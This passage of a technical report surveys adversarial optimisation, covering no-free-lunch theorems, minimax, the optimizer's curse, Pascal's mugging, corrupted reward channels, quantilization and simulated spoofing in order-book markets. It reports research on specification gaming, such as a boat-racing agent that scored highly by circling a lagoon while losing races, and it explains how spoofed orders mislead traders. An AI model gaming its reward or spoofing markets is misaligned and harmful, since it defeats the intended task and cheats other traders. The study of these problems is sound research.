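In *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, Lehre and Lin (2024) proved a seemingly opposite result. They consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and there is a single *pure* Nash equilibrium, where neither player mixes strategies. The theorem doesn't cover matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The payoffs form a table with n rows for one player's strategies and n columns for the other's. An algorithm queries the table by naming a row and a column, and gets back the payoff. Its queries are counted until it first tries the equilibrium's row or its column. If shuffling the rows and columns of any game in the class gives another game in the class, and all games are equally likely, every algorithm needs the same number of queries on average.

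The proof deletes the queried row and column after each query, so the equality holds among algorithms that never return to a row or column, but not among algorithms in general. In a three-by-three table, an algorithm that moves down the diagonal averages 1.56 queries, while one that stays in the first row and tries each column in turn averages 1.67.

The two results are compatible because they concern different goals and use different rules for queries. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, the goal is to find one strategy with a good payoff against its worst reply. An algorithm may try several replies to the same strategy, which is how the best program in the example earned 0.72. Lehre and Lin ask how soon an algorithm comes across part of an equilibrium, and their proof rules out trying several replies to the same strategy.

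They also give lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find the equilibrium. For any algorithm, some n × n table requires at least (n + 1)/2 queries on average. An example is a game of wins, draws and losses in which the equilibrium is a draw, the row player loses everywhere else in that column, and the row player wins in every other column. A query outside the equilibrium's column always returns a win, so it rules out only the column it was made in. With 1,000 strategies each, finding the equilibrium takes 500.5 queries on average. A more general bound applies to any class of games in which every cell could be the equilibrium. If payoffs take k values, each query splits the remaining possibilities into at most k groups, so an algorithm needs at least ⌈log_k(n²)⌉ − 1 queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table with three payoff values, this bound is only 12 queries.

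Structure can make a huge game easy to search. In one of Lehre and Lin's voting games, two groups of n members each vote for or against a proposal, and the first group wins if it has at least as many supporting votes as the second. The algorithm starts with no information about which of each member's two possible votes counts as support. Each group has 2^n strategies, but the algorithm needs a number of queries that grows only in proportion to n. In another voting game, where the first group's votes don't affect the outcome unless they are lopsided enough, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries. Lehre and Lin conclude that competition can help only if the game has a certain structure.

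### Guarantees against any opponent

No-free-lunch theorems concern average performance, and algorithms with the same average can have very different worst cases, as Wolpert and Macready noted in 1997. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wins when the pennies match either always shows heads or chooses heads and tails with equal probability. Both strategies average 0 against an opponent whose frequency of heads is drawn at random from all possible frequencies. But a player who always shows heads can lose a penny every round, while one who mixes equally never averages less than 0 against any opponent.

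John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 extends this guarantee to every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies, then

max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq = v

where pᵀAq is the first player's average payoff. The first player has a mix that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second has one that holds any opponent to v. In the market with a liar who sends 60% of the reports, v is 0. The trader can secure it by never buying, and the liar can enforce it by lying 70% of the time. The guarantee requires knowing the payoffs and the opponent's possible moves, but not which moves the opponent will make.

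An agent that plays repeatedly can manage with less knowledge. The *multiplicative-weights rule* starts by giving each of N options a weight of 1. Each round it picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, learns what every option would have lost on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. Its *regret* is its expected total loss, L, minus the total loss of the best single option, L*. After T rounds, the combined weight of all options is at least e^(−ηL*), because it includes the weight of the best option. One can also show that it is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting these together gives

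L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For 10,000 rounds and 10 options, this is about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the rule and all its weights when setting the losses, as long as it can't foresee the random pick.

Suppose the trader uses this rule to choose among buying on good reports, buying on bad reports and never buying. The asset's value becomes known after each round, so the trader can score all three. Each round's payoff ranges from −1 to +1, which doubles the bound, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 148. Since never buying earns 0, the trader's expected loss is at most 0.015 a round, no matter how the liar switches between lies and truth. If the liar always lies, buying on bad reports would earn about 1,800 in total, so the trader earns at least about 1,650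 without modeling the liar.

This protection depends on the agent seeing the true results. If the liar can also falsify the asset's value after the fact, the bound applies only to the false figures. An impossibility theorem about corrupted rewards limits what any agent can do then.

### Whether heuristics gain from no free lunch

Where the no-free-lunch theorems apply, heuristics and elaborate methods perform equally well on average, so the theorems don't show that simple methods win. A simple rule may save computing time, which can be decisive in a fast market. The theorems neither support nor rule out that advantage, because they are based on the number of queries, not computing time.

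In the two-point problem, suppose f₃ has probability 0.5 and f₂ has probability 0.2. A rule that always starts at A does as well as an optimizer that knows these probabilities. If the probabilities swap, the optimizer switches to B, and its chance of finding a 1 on the first query is 0.3 higher than the rule's. If a liar convinces the optimizer of a swap that hasn't happened, the rule has the 0.3 advantage instead, as in the umbrella example. Which agent does better depends on the environment and on the information the agent trusts.

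An adversary who can predict an agent's choices can exploit it, whether the agent is an optimizer or follows a simple heuristic. If an optimizer always chooses the option with the best record because it expects that option to do best again, an adversary can make that option lose 1 each round and the others lose 0. With 10 options, the optimizer loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, while at least one option has lost no more than 1,000. A heuristic agent that takes the options in a fixed rotation also loses 10,000 to an adversary who knows the order. The multiplicative-weights rule, also a heuristic by this report's definition, avoids this because it picks at random. An agent that calculates an equilibrium mix and draws its moves from it gets similar protection.

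## How false inputs harm a maximizer and when ignoring information pays

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. This happens even when nobody is lying, and a liar can make it much worse. An agent that ignores the source of the false estimates avoids the loss, but it also gives up any true information that source provides.

### The optimizer's curse

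Suppose a company compares three investments that are each worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a company that picks the investment with the highest estimate expects an average gain of 0.85 and gets nothing. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this gap grows with the number of options, to 1.03 standard deviations with four and 1.54 with ten.

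Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never lead to a negative average disappointment. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value, and let c be the option chosen and b the one that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second holds because c has the highest estimate. The last expression averages 0, so the first averages at least 0.

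The curse weakens when the options differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best investment 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper had 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.)

An investment can return less than estimated without being a worse choice than the others. If all three investments are worth 0, no other choice would have earned more. If their values differ and the estimation errors are equally large, the one with the highest estimate still has the best expected return.

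Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. If true values vary around an average m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

If τ and σ are equal, this halves every estimate's distance from the average. The ranking can change only if some estimates are less reliable than others. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain random errors of up to 19 coins, and the highest label is 60. An agent that trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins, while one that allows for the errors takes the box with 50.

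### An adversary who inflates one estimate

Suppose an agent has ten options, nine worth 0 and one a trap worth −5. With honest errors of the same size as before, a maximizer picks the trap less than once in 100 million choices. If a rival adds 10 to the trap's estimate, the maximizer picks it more than 99% of the time, losing 5 each time. An agent that chose at random would lose 0.5 on average.

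Adding harmless options does little to protect the maximizer. With 999 harmless options and one trap, choosing at random loses 0.005 on average, but the maximizer still picks the trap about 95% of the time.

The correction for the optimizer's curse doesn't help here if the agent treats all its estimates as equally reliable, because it shrinks them all in the same proportion and the trap still ranks highest. To avoid the trap, the agent would have to know which estimate the rival could tamper with, or treat an estimate far above the others as a sign of deception.

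### Pascal's mugging

A liar can also exploit a maximizer that doesn't believe the lie. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres. Pascal maximizes expected utility and values happy days of life without limit. The money is worth one happy day to him.

The mugger claims to have magic powers. He first asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal puts this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives the deal an expected value of

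10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists a similar trick. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will repay ten times the wallet's value. When the mugger offers 2,000 times instead, Pascal says he thinks a repayment of 20,000 livres is much less likely. If the probability of a promise falls faster than its size grows, a bigger promise makes the deal worse. The mugger's later claim of magic works because Pascal commits to one probability for promises of every size.

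One solution is to cap utility. If nothing can be worth more than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a day. But the agent then has no reason to prefer two million happy days to one million, even when both are certain. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability assigned to claims that one person can affect enormous value. According to Wikipedia's article on *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could also penalize claims that are probable enough to act on.

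In another version of the problem, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that committing to ignore all blackmail solves that version but not Bostrom's, where the mugger offers a reward. The mugger may not need magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes one who achieves the same effect using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

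### When the results are false too

An agent can usually check reports against results, but sometimes the results are false as well. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be wrong in corrupt states. Their examples are mostly accidents, such as a program in a boat-racing game that got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Their theorems concern the worst case, so they also cover a rival who chooses which states to corrupt, as long as the corruption then stays fixed.

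If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every world. Each world has a mirror image with the same observations, in which a state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t over t steps. So every agent's worst-case regret, measured against an agent that knows the truth, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

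Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common, with at least half of the states open to corruption worth 0.5 or more, at least 90% worth 0.1 or more, and so on.

Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. If 100 states could be corrupt but only two are, either agent's regret can reach 0.99 per step. Once the Bayesian agent has seen every state, it settles on one, but the same observations could come from a world in which that state's true reward is only 0.01 and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1.

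Better information solves the problem without changing how the Bayesian agent decides. If at most k states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2k different states, a majority vote reveals the true reward, and the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. With one corrupt state, observing each reward from three states is enough. Observing it from a single state also works if the agent knows that state is not corrupt.

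### Quantilization

An agent that can't cross-check its information can maximize less. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in 2015, called *quantilization*. The agent ranks actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected hidden loss is at most ten times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. In the example with 1,000 options, if the base distribution gives each option an equal chance, the quantilizer picks the trap at most 1% of the time and loses at most 0.05 on average, whereas the maximizer loses about 4.75. *When to use quantilization* gives the general reason for limiting these probabilities,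 which is that an adversary can put all of the hidden loss on one action if a strategy gives that action much more weight than the base distribution does.

In the easy version of the corrupted-reward problem, Everitt and colleagues let a quantilizer explore every state, then stay in one picked at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. If k of n states are corrupt, setting δ = 1 − √(k/n) limits its average regret to

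1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, δ is about 0.968 and roughly 32 states qualify. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and the other qualifying states are worth at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

In a simulation on a small grid, four tiles were worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. A learner that usually took the action with the highest estimated value earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the best quantilizer earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the best quantilizer earned 0.38.

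Quantilization misses real opportunities. If one of 1,000 options is worth 10, the others are worth 0 and the estimates are accurate, a maximizer gains 10, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% gains 0.1 on average. A quantilizer may therefore lose to a maximizer when nobody is lying.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is limited to cases where actions may be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden gains are unlimited and hidden losses are limited, either maximizing or imitating the base distribution has a better guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks with flawed scoring, quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two.

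MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of ten applies to each decision, so a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. A rival who can plant enough false options to fill the top 10% also defeats a quantilizer.

### The case for ignoring information

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes finding the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky's arguments convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concludes that when he can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field, he should keep his prior beliefs however convincing an argument seems.

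Bayes' rule supports this policy:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then hears a convincing argument for it. If false claims are as likely as true ones to come with such an argument, the probability should stay at 20%. A listener who wrongly thinks true claims are nine times as likely to come with one raises it to 69%.

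Gigerenzer and Brighton give a statistical argument for ignoring information even when no one is lying. The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of its squared bias, its variance, and noise that no method can remove. Flexible methods tend to have less bias, but their predictions vary more with the particular data they receive.

Suppose an unknown quantity is 0.3, and each reading of it has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Always guessing 0 gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. The average of four readings has no bias, but its variance is ¼ = 0.25, so guessing 0 is more accurate on average. Averaging is more accurate only with 12 or more readings. Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic *ecologically rational* when it suits the structure of its environment, as guessing 0 does here.

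A calculating agent can still beat both if it knows that such quantities typically lie about 0.3 from zero. It can then multiply the average of the four readings by 0.26, which cuts its expected squared error to 0.066. But if a liar adds 0.5 to every reading, the plain average has an expected squared error of at least 0.25 no matter how many readings the agent takes, while the fixed guess's error stays at 0.09.

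### Games in which information hurts

In a game, information can also hurt an agent because other players react to it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how this can happen with used cars. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to its seller, and 50% more to the buyer. If neither knows its quality, they can trade at $6,000. On average the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $7,500 to the buyer, so the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer gains $1,500.

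Now suppose the seller knows the car's quality and the buyer is aware of this. The seller accepts $6,000 only if the car is worth less than that to them. Such cars are worth $4,500 to the buyer on average, so the buyer won't pay $6,000. The same happens at any other price up to $10,000, because the cars on offer are worth on average only 75% of the price to the buyer. Trade stops and the seller gains nothing. The seller loses because the buyer knows they are informed. If the seller had learned the quality in secret, they could have sold only the worse cars at $6,000, for an average gain of $1,800.

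Being able to receive messages can be a disadvantage for a similar reason. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) observes that a threat has no effect on someone it can't reach. An extortionist who knows that a target never reads messages has no reason to send a threat.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept these examples and still object to ignoring information as a general policy. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility by its own estimate, as long as nobody else reacts to the agent having it. The agent can ignore the information unless it expects to gain from using it, just as the trader can always decline to buy. Good's result doesn't cover the used-car market, where the harm comes from the buyer's reaction.

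The reply also covers senders who want to mislead. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but must truthfully tell the judge both the method and the result. The best method for the prosecutor always returns "guilty" for guilty defendants and also returns it for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore returns "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. This doubles the conviction rate from the 30% that a perfect investigation would produce, yet the judge is still right 70% of the time.

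The judge's accuracy depends on knowing the method. If the prosecutor can lie about it, a judge who convicts on every "guilty" result may do much worse:

| Investigation | Judge knows the method | Judge trusts every result | Judge always acquits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| "Guilty" for all guilty and 3/7 of innocent defendants | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| "Guilty" for everyone | 70% | 30% | 70% |

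The two sides therefore disagree about whether the agent has a correct model of the liar. Good's theorem averages over the agent's own beliefs, and a liar can try to make those beliefs wrong.

Such errors may be hard to detect. If the judge expects 60% of results to be "guilty" and all of them are, the judge will soon notice the lie. But a hostile investigator could keep the rate at 60% by clearing every guilty defendant and giving a "guilty" result for six in seven innocent ones. A judge who never learned the truth about any case would notice nothing and would reach the right verdict only 10% of the time.

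The Bayesian agent in the corrupted-reward problem fails for the same reason. It gives the true world some probability, but that world produces the same observations as another that the agent considers more likely. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't apply to an agent that knows exactly how observed rewards relate to true ones, because such an agent can work out the true rewards.

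Ignoring a source also takes some knowledge, though less than modeling a liar. A judge who always acquits needs to know that most defendants are innocent, but not how the prosecutor lies. If the 30% figure also came from the prosecutor and 80% of defendants are actually guilty, this judge is right only 20% of the time.

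## Simulated markets with fake orders

Researchers can simulate the same market with and without a liar to test whether a source of information is worth reading when someone may be falsifying it. Most of this work uses the *continuous double auction*, the format of most large financial exchanges. Traders may post an offer to buy (a bid) or to sell (an ask) at any time. A new order that matches a waiting one trades at once, at the waiting order's price. Unmatched orders wait in a public list called the *order book*. *Spoofing*, which US law bans, is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand.

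### Trading contests without liars

Simple rules did surprisingly well in trading contests long before anyone simulated spoofing. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that named random prices and had only one constraint, never to trade at a loss. Snashall and Cliff (2019) recount in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* that these *zero-intelligence* traders captured almost the same share of the possible gains from trade as humans did. This was partly due to the setup. Cliff had shown in 1997 that random prices happened to average out at the equilibrium price with Gode and Sunder's supply and demand curves, but not with others.

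In 1990 and 1991 the Santa Fe Institute held a double-auction tournament for computer programs. The winner, by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited until the other programs had brought the best bid and best ask close together, then took the deal. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 of the programs and found that this rule of thumb did significantly better than more complex ones. The losers included programs that predicted prices statistically and programs built on what Rust and colleagues call "explicit optimizing principles". But the waiting rule works only if other programs make offers.

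IBM researchers then had programs and people trade in the same market. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001) reports that the programs consistently gained significantly more than the humans. Some programs used a version of GD, which estimates the chance that each price will trade and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Others used a version of ZIP, which raises or lowers a profit margin depending on whether orders succeed or fail. Snashall and Cliff note that GD and ZIP performed too similarly to tell which was better.

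Later tests showed how much such rankings depend on the opponents. For years, an adaptive strategy called AA was considered the best. In a 2015 master's thesis, Vach ran AA against ZIP and GDX, IBM's extension of GD, in different proportions. GDX came first in 14 of the 25 mixtures that contained more than one strategy, AA in 10 and ZIP in one. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran over 3.4 million sessions and found that simpler strategies routinely beat AA when supply and demand kept changing.

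Computing time matters too. In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) tested GDX against a rule called Giveaway, which always offers the worst price it is allowed to accept but can still trade at a better one. For example, a Giveaway buyer with a limit of 105 who meets an ask of 100 pays only 100. In a simulator that paused the market while each program calculated, GDX won 12,335 of 19,000 sessions. When the programs ran in parallel, which put slow programs at a disadvantage, Giveaway won 11,292. It won 13,538 when the equilibrium price also kept moving. But running in parallel didn't help every simple rule. A rule that beats the best price on its side of the book by a penny won 11,338 sessions against GDX in the paused market and only 3,927 in the parallel one.

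### A market with two kinds of trader

Nobody in those contests was trying to plant false beliefs. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, added a spoofer to a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. They trade one security, whose underlying value r changes at every time step:

rₜ = max{0, κ r̄ + (1 − κ) rₜ₋₁ + uₜ}

Here r̄ is the long-run average of 100,000, κ is 0.05, and uₜ is a random shock. The value drifts 5% of the way back to its average at each step. A run lasts 10,000 steps, and each trader arrives about once every 200 steps. On arrival, the trader gets a noisy reading of the current value, is assigned by coin flip to buy or sell, cancels its old order, and posts a new one for a single unit. Traders have private reasons to hold more or less of the security, so trade can benefit both sides. A buyer's *surplus* is what the unit is worth to it at the end,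 minus the price it paid.

Every trader first estimates the final value. It averages its previous estimate and its new reading, giving more weight to the more precise one, then allows for the drift back to 100,000. It adds its private value to this estimate to get its valuation, v.

A *zero-intelligence* (ZI) trader in this model offers to buy at v minus a random margin, for example between 0 and 1,000, or to sell at v plus such a margin. In some versions, it takes the best price on offer if that gives it a large enough share of its margin. Apart from this, it ignores the order book.

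A *heuristic belief learning* (HBL) trader, whose method descends from GD, uses the book to estimate the chance that a bid at price P will trade:

f(P) = [T(P) + A(P)] / [T(P) + A(P) + R(P)]

T(P) is the number of recent bids at P or less that traded, A(P) the number of asks at P or less, and R(P) the number of rejected bids at P or more. A bid of P will probably trade if lower bids did, and probably won't if higher bids were rejected. The trader then picks the price that maximizes its expected surplus, (v − P) × f(P). This makes it an explicit optimizer despite its name, while a ZI trader is a heuristic agent.

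### How a fake order moves the estimates

The spoofer posts a bid for 200 units one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. Ordinary orders are for one unit, so the best bid can fill a sell order before it reaches the spoofer's. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer cancels its order and reposts it just below the new best bid. Wang and colleagues let the spoofer react instantly, so the fake order never trades.

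HBL traders count a bid that has waited too long as rejected. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 105. It remembers two successful bids at each of 100, 101 and 102, three rejected bids at 100, and one bid at 102 that is still waiting. No seller has asked for 102 or less. The spoofer then bids for 200 units at 101, and these bids wait long enough to count fully as rejected.

| Bid | Estimated chance of trading | Expected surplus | Chance with the fake order | Expected surplus with the fake order |
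|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1.67 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 101 | 80% | 3.20 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 102 | 86% | 2.57 | 86% | 2.57 |

The buyer would have bid 101 and now bids 102. If a bid of 101 actually still has an 80% chance of being accepted, the fake orders have cost the buyer 0.63 in expected surplus. HBL sellers also react, because their formula counts bids as evidence that a price will be accepted. 200 bids at 101 make an ask of 101 look safe, so the sellers have no reason to ask for less.

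The fake order doesn't affect v, the trader's valuation, because v comes from the trader's own readings. An HBL buyer may therefore pay more than it needs to, but it won't bid more than v. The collector with the forged certificate was worse off because the forgery changed the collector's valuation.

### What spoofing cost

Wang and colleagues first kept every trader's strategy fixed to isolate the effect of spoofing. For each setting, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair had the same arrivals, values and readings, but only one had a spoofer. In the 28-trader markets, spoofing made the HBL traders as a group lose 184 on average, while the ZI traders gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, the HBL traders lost 238 and the ZI traders gained 40. ZI traders gained because misled HBL buyers paid them more.

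These losses are small. The HBL group lost about 1% of all traders' combined earnings in the smaller markets, where the total is about 18,000, and about 0.6% in the larger ones, where it is about 43,000. The spoofer gained even less in a test where it bought one unit cheaply, waited, and sold it. Placing fake buy orders while it waited raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 with 28 traders, and from 46.3 to 50.5 with 65.

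Prices rose in every market after the spoofer arrived. The rise tended to grow where HBL traders were the majority, since each one's higher bids confirmed the others' estimates. It faded where ZI traders were more common, because their unchanged prices partly corrected the error.

### When traders could switch strategies

A 1% loss may not be enough to make traders stop using the order book. Wang and colleagues therefore let traders choose among seven versions of ZI and four of HBL, and looked for approximate Nash equilibria. They did this in nine markets, which differ in how strongly the value fluctuates (shocks) and how inaccurate the traders' readings of it are (noise). The table gives the percentage of HBL traders in each equilibrium.

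| Shocks | Noise | 28 traders, honest | 28 traders, spoofed | 65 traders, honest | 65 traders, spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 88, 98 | 78 | 71, 73, 95 | 70, 70 |
| Low | Medium | 100 | 91 | 79, 83 | 80 |
| Low | High | 100 | 87 | 94 | 74, 80 |
| Medium | Low | 0, 58 | 0 | 57 | 41, 50 |
| Medium | Medium | 0, 43, 62 | 0, 24, 34 | 56, 56 | 52 |
| Medium | High | 100 | 81 | 86 | 75, 76 |
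| High | Low | 0, 0 | 0 | 37 | 0, 29 |
| High | Medium | 0 | 0 | 32, 37 | 0 |
| High | High | 87 | 97 | 89 | 71 |

Spoofing usually lowered the HBL share by about 5 to 20 percentage points, but HBL traders remained the majority wherever readings were very noisy. Traders with poor information of their own have the most to learn from other people's orders, even if some are fake. When shocks are large and readings are good, old orders are a poor guide to the current value. In that setting, with 28 traders, nobody used HBL even without spoofing.

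Some markets don't fit the pattern. With 28 traders, high shocks and high noise, the HBL share rose from 87% to 97% under spoofing. HBL disappeared in two others, where the only equilibrium found under spoofing had no HBL traders. One had 28 traders, medium shocks and low noise, and the other had 65 traders, high shocks and medium noise. The search may have missed equilibria, and it approximated each large game with a game of four or five players, so a difference of a few percentage points in a single market probably means little.

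The share of HBL traders also doesn't measure how much more they earn. In an equilibrium that contains both kinds of trader, both earn about the same, because otherwise traders would switch. Competition therefore keeps both kinds in most of these markets.

Traders as a group lost the most where HBL disappeared. In the 65-trader market with high shocks and medium noise, their combined surplus fell by about 5%, far more than when strategies were fixed. With high shocks and low noise, combined surplus was 41,815 in the spoofed equilibrium with 29% HBL traders and 39,502 in the one with none. HBL traders generally help prices reflect the underlying value, which benefits ZI traders too.

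### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange could make spoofing harder by hiding the best few prices on each side of the book. Wang and colleagues call this *cloaking*. The spoofer then has to place its order below the first visible bid, where it has less influence, and can't see exactly which orders protect it from trading.

The test used 64 ordinary traders and one that could choose whether to spoof. In the market with low shocks and high noise, this trader always spoofed when the whole order book was visible and never did when the exchange hid one or two price levels. Hiding one level raised the other traders' combined surplus by about 0.4%. In the market with high shocks and low noise, hiding one level lowered their surplus slightly or by about 1%, depending on the equilibrium. Hiding four levels led them to abandon HBL entirely and lowered their surplus by about 5%.

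A spoofer can probe for the hidden prices by posting small bids at higher and higher levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and the risk of an unwanted trade generally outweigh the gain. The spoofer usually needed several attempts per time step to do better than without probing, though in one equilibrium a single bold attempt was enough.

### Optimizers that skip a price level

Traders can also protect themselves. Wang and colleagues let HBL traders ignore all orders at one price level when estimating f(P), with the calculation otherwise unchanged. In honest markets, ignoring the best bid and ask reduced an HBL trader's surplus by between 1% and 2%. Ignoring the second level, where the fake orders usually sit, caused no measurable loss.

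Skipping the second level recovered essentially all the earnings that traders lost to spoofing. In the market with low shocks and high noise, a population of ordinary HBL traders that remember the last five trades earned about 42,100 without a spoofer and 41,690 with one. A population that skipped the second level earned 42,120 with the spoofer present. In the market with high shocks and low noise, the best equilibria gave about 41,780 without a spoofer, 41,550 with one, and 41,780 with one when traders could skip the level.

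Traders didn't always adopt the better method when it was available. In two of the four spoofed equilibria found for the low-shock, high-noise market, they all still used ordinary HBL.

The spoofer could respond by moving its fake order down a level, but the order has less effect there. Against ordinary HBL traders in the low-shock, high-noise market, spoofing just below the best bid raised the spoofer's profit from 483 to 525, while spoofing below the second-best bid raised it only to 488. In the other two markets tested, moving the order down reduced the gain from spoofing by about three quarters.

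A second variant shifts the HBL trader's chosen price by a small random amount. Bidding slightly more than the calculation recommends raised surplus with or without a spoofer, probably because HBL optimizes only the current order, without accounting for later chances to trade. The shift did little to reduce the harm from spoofing itself. Traders that combined both changes did well in markets with and without spoofing.

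### What the traders read and how they choose

ZI and HBL traders differ in two ways at once, so the first results don't by themselves show that heuristics beat optimizers. HBL traders compare expected surpluses and read the order book, while ZI traders do neither. ZI traders are also less simple than their name suggests, because they update their valuations by Bayes' rule, with the correct parameters for the market, and the search for equilibria selects good margins for them. Both types estimate value in the same careful way, and the experiment compares two ways of setting a price.

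The price-skipping variant does better than the main comparison at separating the effect of an agent's information from the effect of its optimizing. The variant still picks the price with the highest expected surplus, but removing one input removed most of the harm, which suggests that the information caused the harm rather than the optimizing. The change required knowing only where fake orders tend to be. This was enough partly because the spoofer always faked demand, and always in the same place.

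The opposite test would use a rule-following trader that reads the order book. In *Impact of False Information from Spoofing Strategies*, Li and Yang simulated 200 traders of roughly this kind, called chartists. A chartist adds up the recent price trend, the imbalance between bids and asks, and some random noise, and buys if the total is positive. Chartists don't compare expected outcomes, but spoofing still misled them, and they lost money when the price returned to normal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chartists also follow price trends and might have lost money on the false trend alone.

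Li and Yang's model also contains 200 fundamentalists, who compare the price with the security's true value and ignore the order book. The false orders still affected them by moving the price. They lost money while the spoofer was active and made a profit as the price recovered.

Neither study includes an optimizer that ignores the order book. Such a trader could calculate its best margin from its own past trades, and comparing it with ZI would show how much optimizing helps when fake orders can't directly affect the calculation.

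### Stronger spoofers

The 2021 study uses a crude spoofer. Gu, Wang and colleagues built better ones in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* and tested them on 12 ZI and 12 HBL traders. Each spoofer posts the usual fake bid for 200 units and a real offer to sell one unit. The baseline version asks one tick more than the estimated final value. A tuned version adds the markup that earned most in trial runs, and a third uses reinforcement learning to choose a markup based on current market conditions.

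The tuned and learned spoofers earned much more than the baseline, especially in thinly traded markets, and generally left HBL traders worse off. ZI traders gained in every market with every spoofer. HBL traders could also gain from the baseline spoofer, because it sold at such low prices that they saved more than they lost by overbidding. Because the numbers of HBL and ZI traders were fixed, these results don't show whether HBL traders would have switched strategies.

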